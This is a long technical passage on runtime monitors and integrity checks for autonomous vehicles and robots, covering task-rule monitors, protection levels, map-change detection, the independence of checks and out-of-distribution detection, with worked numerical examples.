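Suppose a collision monitor requires at least 5 m to the nearest object, 3 seconds to a possible collision and 0.3 m to the edge of the road. A car in a closed but empty freeway lane might have 45 m, 9 seconds and 0.8 m, which easily meets all three requirements. In the open lane beside it, a merging lorry might leave the car only 2.5 seconds. The monitor would then reject the open lane and accept the closed one. This pattern fits one of Waymo's two explanations for its Bay Area work-zone entries, which is that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

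### Tsai and Hariri's experiment

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, added task rules to this kind of monitor and tested the result in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. They write the task as

φ = (C, G, R, T)

where C is the set of checkpoints to visit, G the goal region, R the restricted regions and T the remaining fuel budget. These are the same four parts as in the robot's formula, but the monitor gives a yes or no instead of a margin.

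It uses two sets of acceptable states. S_p contains the states that pass the three collision and road-edge tests above. S_m contains those from which the vehicle can still complete the task within its rules and budget. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next H states under that command and updates the record of task progress at each one. It accepts the command only if

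(x̂ₖ, ẑₖ) ∈ S_p ∩ S_m for k = 1, …, H

where x̂ₖ is the predicted state of the vehicle and ẑₖ the predicted progress. At the first state outside the sets, it rejects the command and a fallback takes over, which follows the lane and slows down.

To see whether this works, Tsai and Hariri used fault injection, meaning that they deliberately put errors into the system and watched what followed. Earlier studies mostly put errors into sensors, perception software or low-level control. Here, the errors went into the planner's high-level commands:

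- a checkpoint fault makes the vehicle late for a required checkpoint or makes it skip the checkpoint
- a restricted-zone fault sends it along the edge of a restricted region or straight through
- a future-infeasibility fault wastes time or fuel until the rest of the task no longer fits the budget

Each fault also has a trigger location, a duration, a severity and an expected consequence. Some faults persisted, while others partly recovered.

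Tsai and Hariri compared six configurations under identical traffic and faults, with 108 runs each. One used ORCA, an open-source method for avoiding moving obstacles. The 95% intervals on the success figures are about ±0.09.

| Configuration | Success | Task faults detected | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Task monitor, current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
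| Collision monitor with prediction | 0.48 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| ORCA | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Simplex with collision rules | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Task and collision monitor with prediction | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The proposed monitor raised the number of successful runs from about 48 to about 79 and halved the violations of restricted regions. It took only 0.08 milliseconds per step. None of the three collision-based methods detected any task faults. With one of them, ORCA, the vehicle entered restricted regions more often than with no monitor, though the difference could be due to chance.

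The second row is the most useful for a designer. A monitor that had the task rules but checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback 30 times per run, yet the planner completed no more tasks than it did without a monitor. The monitor often intervened too late for the planner to have much chance of completing the task.

Tsai and Hariri then varied H, the number of steps the monitor looks ahead. The last column gives the share of acceptable commands that the monitor rejected in separate runs without faults.

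| Steps ahead | Success | Faults detected in advance | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per run | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 16.8 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 0.02 |

Success rises sharply between two and four steps, while the detection rate falls steadily as the number of steps increases. A designer who tuned the monitor for detection would therefore choose the setting with the lowest success. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise, but eight steps had about the same success and fewer false rejections.

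Another experiment used a network that had learned highway driving by trial and error in place of the rule-based planner. Over 36 runs per configuration, the success rate was 0.28 for the network alone, 0.25 with a collision-only Simplex monitor and 0.75 with the proposed monitor. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on how the planner produces its commands.

### What the numbers support

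The main gain is probably real within this simulator. The published intervals match what 108 independent runs would give, but the runs aren't fully independent because they share three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts. Even if they were only as informative as 27 independent runs, the 29-point gap would still be more than twice its standard error. The difference between 0.44 and 0.48 is too small to support a conclusion either way.

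The collision monitors receive no checkpoints, restricted regions or budget, so they couldn't have detected a task fault however well they worked. Their zeros are therefore a weaker finding than they appear. Comparing the proposed monitor with a planner that replans using the same task information would have been more informative.

The faults also match the monitor's checks, with one kind each for checkpoints, restricted regions and the budget. All of them are errors in commands, and the monitor's own copy of the restricted regions stays correct throughout. In the Phoenix work-zone entries, by contrast, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. A monitor without those closures on its map would have accepted every command. A test closer to the Phoenix case would leave the commands unchanged and delete a region from the monitor's map, or shift it by a few metres.

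Tsai and Hariri also list the causes of 30 remaining failures. (A success rate of 0.73 implies 29 failures, so the list may come from the four-step version, which scored 0.72.) In all 30, the fallback had taken over at some point. The vehicle broke the collision or road-edge rules in 24 and entered a restricted region in the other 6. They conclude that the weakness lies mainly in recovery, not detection. Their conclusion is mostly fair, but the monitor detected the task fault late or not at all in 9 of the 30.

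One reason for these failures may be that the published procedure never checks the fallback. It predicts what the planner's command would do and, if the prediction is bad, switches to lane following without checking where the lane leads. The Simplex test described above checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe after one more step. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the monitor predicts only 1 second ahead, it rejects the command 20 m before the restricted region, and the car crosses the boundary at about 14 m/s. The monitor would have to predict at least 2 seconds ahead for the car to stop in time. However, the violation rate stayed at 0.15 for every value of H, so short prediction can't be the whole explanation. The fallback may have followed its lane into the region.

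The false-rejection figures rest on very little data. The success rates in the fault-free runs are 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00, all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting. They also count commands, while an operator cares about trips. At four steps, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands, and the published averages imply about 17 commands per run. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate, meaning the share of correct runs with at least one alarm, would be

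1 − 0.92¹⁷ ≈ 0.76

False alarms probably cluster in a few difficult trips, so they would affect a smaller share of trips than if they were spread evenly. But even a low rate of false alarms per command can disturb most trips.

### Dangers that no rule mentions

A rule monitor would also have let the van drive into the flooded creek. Suppose the written task is to reach the customer within 12 minutes and stay out of the flower market, a restricted region. The crossing route takes 6 minutes on the map and stays far from the market, so every rule holds with a good margin. Like the PDM score, the formula has no term for water depth, so predicting more steps ahead would give the same result. A rule monitor permits anything its rules don't cover, unlike a planner based on Inverse Reward Design, which is cautious about unfamiliar features.

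In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) call checks of this kind "structurally blind" to whatever the engineer didn't think of. Their system, SafeGate, is for household and assistance robots that take spoken or written commands. A language model lists the hazards a command could involve, and the system then looks for each one in a library of human-written templates. A template supplies invariants (conditions that must hold throughout), guards (conditions to check before a particular action) and abort conditions (reasons to halt at once).

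If the language model identifies a hazard that has no template, SafeGate doesn't authorise the command, but defers to the user and requests a new template. Nav2's behaviour tree has no such option, because a step can only succeed, fail or continue. But SafeGate defers only if the model identifies the hazard. If the scene description lists the crossing as an ordinary road, the model is unlikely to identify water as a hazard.

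Learning the rules from data leaves similar gaps. EvoPlan shields a robot using limits written as STL formulas, which Nukapotula and colleagues extracted from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. Their program derived 17 "always" rules, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 m. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers distorted them to create bad examples, for instance by making the robot speed or crowd someone.

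They then withheld one class of distortion at a time and measured how much of the detection due to the distortions remained. A little over half remained for clearance and social distance, 10% for speed and turning, and 4% for crowd density. Even the complete set of rules flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people in simulated runs, and it also flagged 22% of the 2,599 stretches without contact.

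### Monitoring what the plan assumes

A designer can also write down the assumptions a plan depends on and monitor them. Planners that work from temporal logic usually prove that the robot will achieve its goal if the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid but guarantees nothing about the goal. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021) calls the result a silent mission failure if the user can't tell whether the robot achieved its goal.

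The example is a drone that searches an area for a missing person by photographing it cell by cell. The plan counts a cell as searched once the drone has been there and the detector has returned a result. This assumes that the photograph covers the whole cell, which is false if the drone was tilting. The search can then end with a report that nobody is there, although part of the ground was never photographed. While the camera is operating, the monitor therefore checks that the drone is within 1 m of its target, more than 8 m up, and tilted by less than 0.0523 radians (3 degrees). A second monitor measures how far the drone has strayed into a no-fly zone.

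Zudaire and colleagues flew this mission with a small real drone over 116 cells, each 4 by 4 m, and found violated assumptions in the records afterwards. In simulation, a fixed-wing aircraft used such monitors during flight. As the wind rose, the monitor predicted that the aircraft would miss its next target by more than 100 m, and the system computed new trajectories until it found one that would reach the target. Later the wind became too strong, and the aircraft returned to its launch point. These flights show that the approach can run on cheap hardware, but Zudaire and colleagues don't report how many violations the monitors missed or how many false alarms they raised.

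Monitors can contain mistakes too. The simplified code in the 2021 paper checks that the roll angle is below 0.0523 but doesn't take its absolute value, so a drone with a roll of -20 degrees would pass. The follow-up by Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues (2022), *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, takes the absolute value, but its listing accepts any height above zero. The no-fly-zone check in the same listing depends on the drone's reported position, just as Nav2's keepout zones depend on the pose estimate.

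A later system tries to repair the plan as well. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024), a robot must go from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. The plan uses the aisle and assumes that the obstacle will stay in the walkway. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, the monitor reports the violation, and the system weakens the assumption to allow the move. No plan built from the robot's existing skills now works, so the system proposes a new skill, going through the walkway, and builds a new plan that uses it. An earlier method would have had the robot wait for the obstacle to leave. Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated their system on a real robot in a factory-like setting.

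This works because the robot's model already contains the obstacle and its possible locations. For the creek, someone would have to add "the crossing is dry" to the list of assumptions and connect it to a measurement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording five things for every monitored condition. For the crossing, the entries might be:

| Item | Entry for the crossing |
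|---|---|
| Assumption | The road from C to E is dry |
| Signal and update rate | Water gauge at the creek, every 5 minutes |
| Threshold | Water above the road surface, or no reading for 10 minutes |
| Response and deadline | Close the edge and search again before the van leaves junction W |
| Who confirms or resolves it | The operator's dispatcher |

The deadline is needed because the two routes divide at W, 1 minute after the depot, and any later alarm means turning back. The 10-minute limit guards against stale information, which is one way monitors themselves fail. Without it, if a gauge broke on a dry day, the crossing would stay open through the next flood.

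## Checking position and map against independent evidence

A rule monitor can approve a command that takes the vehicle into a restricted region if the pose estimate or the stored map is wrong. A vehicle can't look up its true position while driving, so a check has to compare pieces of evidence that ought to agree.

### The residual test

Suppose a van has three sensors that each report its position along a street, in metres. A standard model of their readings is

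z = Hx + f + noise

Here z lists the three readings, x is the true position, and f lists the faults, meaning errors beyond the sensors' ordinary noise. The matrix H converts a position into the readings that perfect sensors would give there. All three sensors report the position directly, so H is a column of three ones.

The least-squares fit is the position x̂ that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and Hx̂:

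x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

With three equally precise sensors, this is simply the average reading. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the disagreement that remains.

The monitor raises an alarm when |r|²/σ² exceeds a threshold γ, where σ is the standard deviation of each sensor's noise. If the noise is normal and independent between sensors, and nothing is faulty, this ratio follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. Noise alone then pushes the ratio above γ with probability exp(−γ/2), so a designer who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 tests sets γ to 2 ln 1,000, or 13.8. If σ is 1 m, the alarm sounds when the residual is longer than 3.7 m.

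The table shows three faults, leaving out the noise.

| Fault (m) | Error in fitted position (m) | Residual (m) | Length of residual (m) | Sensor with the largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 1.67 | (3.33, −1.67, −1.67) | 4.08 | Sensor 1, which is faulty |
| (5, 5, 0) | 3.33 | (1.67, 1.67, −3.33) | 4.08 | Sensor 3, which is healthy |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5.00 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | None |

The position error grows from row to row, but the residual doesn't. In the middle row, the alarm is correct, but suspicion falls on the wrong sensor. The fault (5, 5, 0) is the sum of (5, 5, 5), which leaves no residual, and (0, 0, −5), so two sensors that read 5 m too high leave the same residual as the third sensor reading 5 m too low.

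If two of three sensors share the same 5 m error, a program that drops the most suspicious sensor and tests again would drop the healthy one. The other two agree perfectly, so the second test passes, but the position error grows from 3.33 m to 5 m. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in satellite positioning in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*. When buildings reflect several satellite signals at once, dropping the worst-looking signal can remove the wrong one, so they use this step only as a first screen.

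Noise makes detection less certain. At a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 tests, the monitor detects the 4.08 m residual about 69% of the time. At one per 100,000, the rate Hu and colleagues chose for their first screen, it would detect the residual only about 27% of the time.

### Faults that leave no residual

The last row of the table is an example of a general rule. A fault does not change the residual if it lies in the column space of H, which is the set of all vectors Hc. These vectors are the patterns of readings that a shift in position could produce.

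Proof: let f = Hc. Then

z = Hx + Hc + noise = H(x + c) + noise

These are the readings that healthy sensors would give at position x + c. The least-squares estimate x̂ shifts by exactly c, so subtracting Hx̂ removes the whole fault and leaves only noise in the residual.

This is the matrix form of the earlier indistinguishability argument. A lower threshold or a better statistic therefore won't help, and detection requires a sensor whose reading doesn't fit the pattern.

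Most faults lie partly inside the column space. If θ is the angle between the fault and that space, the residual without noise has length

|r| = |f| sin θ

*S2S-FDD* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in industrial machinery, proves this for a general linear model. For (5, 5, 0), |f| is 7.07 m and sin θ is 0.577, which gives the 4.08 m in the table. The theorem also includes a lower bound on the residual that is positive for every fault. As printed, that bound can't be right, because the fault (5, 5, 5) has a residual of zero. Designers have reason to doubt any guarantee that every sufficiently large fault will be detected.

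*Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in systems that change over time, where a different starting state can explain most of a fault. It calculates how much of each possible fault the unknown starting state would hide. The calculation needs only the system's equations, so a designer can do it before the vehicle drives.

Faults of this kind can easily occur on a real van. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner both find the van's position by matching their readings to the same map, and a survey error has shifted that map by 5 m. Both positions are then 5 m off, and only the satellite receiver gives a different one, as in the middle row of the table. If software also converts the satellite coordinates using the map's wrong origin, all three positions match but are 5 m off.

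A fourth sensor that doesn't use the map would expose the error. The fault becomes (5, 5, 5, 0), and the residual vector is 4.33 m long, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 4.03 m for three degrees of freedom. But the new sensor has the largest residual, even though it is the only one that is right. The residual test can therefore justify distrusting the position, but deciding which sensor to believe requires other evidence.

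### Protection levels

Aircraft that land by satellite navigation have long needed a bound on their position error. Integrity monitoring provides one, and *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) traces the method from aviation to road vehicles and a recent mobile-phone standard. The method compares the alert limit, which is the largest position error the task can tolerate, with the protection level, which is the bound the system computes for its current error. The real error should exceed the protection level only with a stated, very small probability.

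| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Error ≤ protection level ≤ alert limit | The position is fit for use |
| Protection level > alert limit | The system declares the position unavailable |
| Protection level < error ≤ alert limit | Misleading information, though the error is still tolerable |
| Protection level ≤ alert limit < error | Hazardously misleading information |

The last row is a false success in positioning. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline to it, the time to alert. The paper defines the hazardous event as one in which the system declares the position available, the error exceeds the alert limit, and no effective warning arrives within the time to alert. A system can therefore have a large error and still meet its integrity requirement if it warns in time.

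The simplest calculation assumes that no sensor is faulty. Suppose the position estimate has a standard deviation σ of 0.10 m, its error is normal with mean zero, and the designer allows a risk of 1 in 10 million, counting errors in both directions. With Q(K) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds K,

2Q(K) = 10⁻⁷, so K = 5.33 and the protection level is Kσ = 0.53 m

To cover faults as well, Hu and colleagues use a method from aviation called solution separation. The monitor recomputes the position without a suspect sensor and compares the result with the estimate from all sensors. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the monitor withdraws the protection level. If they don't, a fault may still be present, but its effect is unlikely to exceed the threshold plus an allowance for noise in the remaining sensors, so the protection level must be at least that sum.

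Suppose that the 0.10 m estimate is the average of three sensors with a standard deviation of 0.17 m each. Each sensor is faulty with a probability of 1 in 10,000, as is the map that sensors 1 and 2 share, and the designer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 checks. Ignoring the rare cases with two faults at once, the protection levels come out as follows:

| Faults covered | Threshold (m) | Allowance for noise (m) | Protection level (m) |
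|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Any one sensor | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Any one sensor, or the shared map | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1.20 |

The sensors are the same in every row, and only the designer's list of possible faults changes. Allowing for a fault in the shared map raises the protection level a lot because only sensor 3 remains when the map is excluded. A car 2.1 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so a designer might set the alert limit at 0.8 m. The car could then drive with the protection levels in the first two rows, but not with the one in the last row.

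The calculation covers only faults on the list. A particle filter that has converged on the wrong aisle may also report a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the resulting protection level of 0.53 m would be too small by several metres. If the list covers the relevant faults, a goal check can use the protection level directly, accepting an arrival only when the estimated distance to the goal plus the protection level is within the task's tolerance. For an estimated distance of 0.10 m, the real distance is then at most 0.63 m, subject to the stated risk.

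### Protection levels on the road

Hu and colleagues tested their method on two drives in Hong Kong, combining satellite signals with an inertial sensor. They considered faults in any one satellite, in a whole satellite constellation such as GPS, and in any two of these at once. The horizontal alert limit was 15 m.

| | Main road | Dense city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 21.8 km | 4.5 km |
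| Valid protection levels that covered the error | 1,310 of 1,310 | 1,241 of 1,241 |
| Largest horizontal error with a valid protection level | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Share of the drive with a usable horizontal position | 87.72% | 20.83% |

In the city, the method guarded against position errors mainly by declaring the position unusable. When the 56.5 m error occurred, the protection level was even larger and exceeded the alert limit, so the system rejected the position. A robotaxi that stopped whenever this happened would hardly move, so it would need cameras, laser scanners or other evidence to make its position usable more often.

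The fifteen-metre alert limit is also too loose to catch many of the failures in this field. That distance spans four freeway lanes, so a position that passes the test doesn't show whether a car is inside or outside a line of cones.

The perfect score in the second row is encouraging, but it can't confirm a risk of 1 in 10 million. Even if all 2,551 results were independent, zero failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.12%, more than 10,000 times the permitted risk. Successive errors on a drive are strongly correlated, so the evidence is weaker than that. Hu and colleagues describe the drives as consistency checks, not validation.

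They also added false offsets to the satellite signals. One offset grew by 2 m per second up to 80 m and never crossed the solution-separation threshold, although another test withdrew the protection level at one moment. Offsets that differed between GPS satellites triggered the first alert after six seconds, in which time a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 90 m. Even so, no valid protection level fell short of the error with any of these offsets. A designer can therefore do without detection if the bound on the error still holds.

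*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on positioning in road tunnels, uses the comparison to define three operating states. The system is nominal when the protection level is within the alert limit and the other checks pass, degraded when the protection level is too large or the sensors can't determine the position well, and in fallback when the protection level itself is invalid. The paper also warns against calling a bound a "protection level" when nobody has measured its coverage, and proposes "candidate conservative bound" instead. Many robots report an uncertainty that is at most a candidate conservative bound.

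### Does the place look right?

A robot can also check its position by comparing what it sees on arrival with what it expects to find there. In an example from Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2007), a robot enters a room that its plan lists as an office, so it expects a desk and a chair. The robot derives these expectations from general knowledge about rooms, so nobody has to write a test for each destination. Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008) tested two versions of this method in simulation and on real robots. One assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that sensors are reliable, while the other uses probabilities.

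The probabilistic version matters because a robot in a kitchen may fail to notice the oven. Bayes' rule shows how much a missing oven should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if kitchen) / P(evidence if office)

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the pose estimate gives a 90% chance that the robot is in the kitchen and a 10% chance that it is in the office next door.

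| Evidence | Probability in the kitchen | Probability in the office | Chance of kitchen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose estimate only | | | 0.90 |
| No oven detected | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| No sink detected | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Desk detected | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The missing oven alone isn't enough to reject the arrival, but the three observations together are. The multiplication assumes that the observations are independent once the room is known. If a trolley blocks the camera's view of both the oven and the sink, the second absence should hardly change the 0.65.

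The starting probability matters even more. If the particle filter has collapsed onto the kitchen and gives a probability of 0.9999, the same three observations reduce it only to 0.97, so the robot would report success while looking at a desk. Using the pose estimate's own confidence as the starting probability lets the belief under test outweigh the evidence against it. A safer choice is the share of past arrivals that turned out to be in the right room.

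Checking the kind of room can't tell the robot which of two kitchens it is in, because every item in the table would be about equally likely in both, so the odds wouldn't change. To tell them apart, the robot needs something unique to the place, such as a room number.

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, can now make such comparisons without a list of objects for each room. In *IROS* (2026), an indoor robot declares arrival only if the similarity between its camera image and a description of the goal exceeds 80%, and a text reader also finds the expected words, such as a room name. The similarity score is not the probability that the robot is right. The text requirement helps distinguish similar rooms, but a corridor sign pointing to a room can contain the same words as the sign on its door. Because the visual test is itself part of the success signal, the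 robot still needs a separate check.

In *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots*, Abaza, Staicu and Doicin (2026) log Nav2's report that the drive is complete and the visual confirmation after arrival as separate events. A reviewer can therefore find the runs in which Nav2 reported success but the view didn't match, which a single "goal reached" flag would hide.

The system made an acceptable choice of destination or response for only 17 of the 28 instructions that the researchers had kept aside for testing. If it picks the wrong room and drives there correctly, a check that compares the view with the chosen room will pass. The check should therefore compare the view with the user's original instruction, preferably without using the same model that chose the room.

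### Has the map changed?

A car can locate itself correctly on a map that no longer matches the road. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, collected the first public dataset of real changes to mapped roads, with 1,043 short drives in six American cities, more than 200 of which include a change. They divided each city into 30 by 30 m squares and counted lane and crosswalk changes on surface streets over five months. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A car met a changed square about once in every 18,000 squares it crossed. A 10 km trip crosses roughly 330 squares, so a car would meet a change about once in 55 such trips.

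Their detector draws the stored map as it should look through the car's front camera. It stacks this drawing with the real image and a copy of that image in which another program has labelled the road and its markings. A neural network then classifies the scene as changed or unchanged. Because real changes are rare, Lambert and Hays made training examples by editing correct maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk or changing the colour of a line. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on changed scenes and the accuracy on unchanged scenes, so guessing gives 50%.

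| What the network receives | Edited maps | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image, labels and map | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| Map only | 84.4% | 54.3% |

The second network received no picture of the road but did just as well on the edited maps. It had learned to spot signs of editing, such as an asymmetrical crosswalk. On real changes, it was barely better than guessing. A tester who used only edited maps would have rated both networks highly.

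*ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) addresses this problem with maps edited by hand to resemble the changes road authorities make. Training on these maps considerably narrowed the gap between edited and real changes. The paper also scores the changed and unchanged parts of the map separately, because if 1% of the map has changed, a program that copies the old map is 99% correct overall without detecting any change. The labels describe how each lane or crosswalk changed (moved, repainted, reassigned to buses, added or removed), which a planner needs to know to close the correct edge.

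The most recent directly comparable detection figures appear to be in *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used Lambert and Hays's data but tested only added and removed crosswalks.

| Method | Changed scenes correct | Unchanged scenes correct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Hays, rerun on this test | 40.0% | 68.2% | 54.1% |
| RTMap | 48.9% | 66.0% | 57.4% |

Du and colleagues' detector missed just over half of the changes and wrongly flagged a third of the unchanged scenes, although they describe it as well suited to finding changes. The older method's score fell from 72.3% to 54.1%, which shows how much the score depends on which changes a test includes. At these error rates, such a detector could help a company decide which streets to survey again, but it is too unreliable to be the only check on a car's map. If each square produced one result and changes were as rare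 as Lambert and Hays found, RTMap would raise about 6,000 false alarms for every real change.

The benchmark also leaves out the changes behind the robotaxi recalls. Lambert and Hays excluded temporary closures, arguing that a car should detect cones and barriers as objects. A high score on their data therefore wouldn't show that a car can recognise a freeway work zone or a flood.

The method also assumes that the car's pose is accurate. If the pose is 2 m off, the drawing of the map lands 2 m from the real markings, and a correct map can look changed. A wrong map can also look correct, which is harder to notice. Suppose a survey has shifted the map of a whole street by 2 m, and the car finds its position by matching the markings to that map. Its pose then shifts by 2 m as well, so the drawing fits the image perfectly. Because the map and the pose move together, this fault is in the column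 space, and only evidence from outside the map can reveal it.

Solving for position and map at once helps when only part of the map is out of date. When RTMap separated outdated map elements from those that still matched and used only the matching ones to find its position, its average sideways error fell from 16 cm to 13 cm.

### Are two checks independent?

All these methods rely on evidence that fails for different reasons than the success signal does. If two checks each miss 1% of wrong arrivals and their errors are independent, 0.01% of wrong arrivals get past both. If a shared cause defeats both checks in 0.5% of wrong arrivals, at least fifty times as many get past both.

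A shared cause of sensor errors also makes a protection level too small. In the earlier example, averaging three sensors with independent errors gave a standard deviation of 0.10 m. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is 0.14 m. The error then exceeds the 0.53 m bound about once in 6,000 times instead of once in 10 million, and the calculation doesn't reveal the problem. Yan and colleagues list ignoring dependence between sensors as one of the main reasons to distrust a reported uncertainty.

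A designer can look for such causes before running any tests, by listing what each check uses. For a warehouse robot, the list might be:

| Check | Sensors | Map or reference | Training data | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal check | Laser scanner, wheel sensors | Floor plan, goal coordinates from the order | None | Particle filter, Nav2 |
| Laser residual test | Laser scanner, wheel sensors | Floor plan | None | Particle filter |
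| Shelf-label reader | Front camera | Label from the order | Images of text | Text reader |
| Description of the view | Front camera | Written description of the aisle | Images and captions from the web | Vision-language model |

The audit then has five steps:

1. Trace every entry back to its origin, including the answer that the check expects. If one order record supplies both the goal coordinates and the expected label, an order with the wrong shelf number satisfies both checks.
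2. For each item that two checks share, write down the most harmful error it could plausibly have, such as a dirty lens, a shifted floor plan or a wrong clock.
3. Put that error into a recorded run or a simulation and see whether both checks still pass.
4. If they do, count them as a single check for that error. Where the error affects the position, add it to the list of faults that the protection level covers.
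5. Stage a large number of wrong arrivals, and compare how often both checks miss with the figure that independence would predict.

In the table, the laser residual test adds almost nothing to the goal check because it uses the same sensors, floor plan and filter. A robot in the wrong one of two identical aisles would pass both. The label reader is far more useful because it shares only the order with the goal check. But it uses the same camera as the description of the view, so a dirty lens could affect both. Whether two checks are independent therefore depends on the kind of error.

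Hu and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own system, which computes a second position from the satellite signals alone. They class this position as "not independent" because the main estimate uses the same signals. A large difference between the two positions raises a warning, but agreement doesn't shrink the protection level.

Two detectors can miss the same change because they share training data, which is easier to overlook than a shared sensor. ArgoTweak and RTMap come from different teams and use different networks, but both draw on the dataset of Lambert and Hays, which leaves out temporary closures. If a car ran detectors from both and they agreed that nothing had changed, that would be weak evidence that a lane was open.

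Repeating one model's answer doesn't create independent evidence either. In Abaza and colleagues' system, a destination becomes a fixed rule once the vision-language model has chosen it repeatedly for the same instruction. They point out that this tests whether the model's answers are stable, not whether they are true. If the model always mistook the store room for the workshop, that mistake would become a rule.

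The fifth step catches shared causes that nobody thought to list. Suppose that in 400 staged wrong arrivals, one check misses 40 and the other misses 20. If the checks fail independently, we would expect both to miss the same arrival in 400 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 2 runs. If they both miss the same 12, they almost certainly share a weakness, and an engineer should look for the cause in those 12 runs. A joint count of 2 is reassuring only for the kinds of error in the test. For example, if both checks rely on a floor plan that was correct in all 400 runs, the test can't show whether an error in that plan would make both fail.

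## Recognising dangers that nobody listed

Rule monitors, protection levels and map comparisons all rely on something a person wrote down beforehand, such as a restricted region or a list of possible faults. All of them can miss a danger that nobody listed, such as a flooded underpass. Researchers have tried to catch these dangers with detectors that learn from recordings of normal or failed runs, or that use a language model's general knowledge.

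### Unfamiliar input

One approach is to raise an alarm when the camera shows something unlike the data used to train the vehicle's software. Researchers usually call such input "out-of-distribution", although they have no agreed definition of the term, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*.

A simple detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Let v be the features of the current image, μ their average over images of normal driving, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The distance is

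d = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Training the detector means computing μ and Σ from normal images, so it needs no images of danger. Engineers often set the threshold at the distance that 95% of normal images stay below.

Suppose there are only two features, brightness and contrast, both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages. They usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. The 95% threshold is then 2.45.

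| Scene | Brightness | Contrast | Distance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sun, water over the road | +2 | +2 | 2.1 | No |
| Thin fog, road open | +2 | −2 | 6.3 | Yes |

The detector stops the van in the harmless fog and lets it drive into the water. Real detectors use many more features, some of which may well respond to water, but the distance still measures how unusual an image is, not how much harm could follow.

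The harm a failure causes depends on what the vehicle is doing. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone fails to detect a bird of an unfamiliar breed. A collision is unlikely if the bird is far away, but failing to detect a nearby tree could make the drone crash. They therefore recommend monitoring how well the whole system will perform, not just how unusual one component's input is.

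A model can fail on a rare kind of scene even when the world hasn't changed since training, because the training data contained too few examples of it. If one training image in 100,000 shows a flood, floods are part of the training distribution, but the model has had little chance to learn what they mean.

A scene made up entirely of familiar objects can also be misleading because of how they are arranged. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a Tesla that followed a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights coming towards it. Each detection was correct, and neither trucks nor traffic lights are unusual on a road. A driver could see at once that the lights didn't apply, but a detector that measures visual strangeness might not have flagged the scene.

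### Does the scene make sense?

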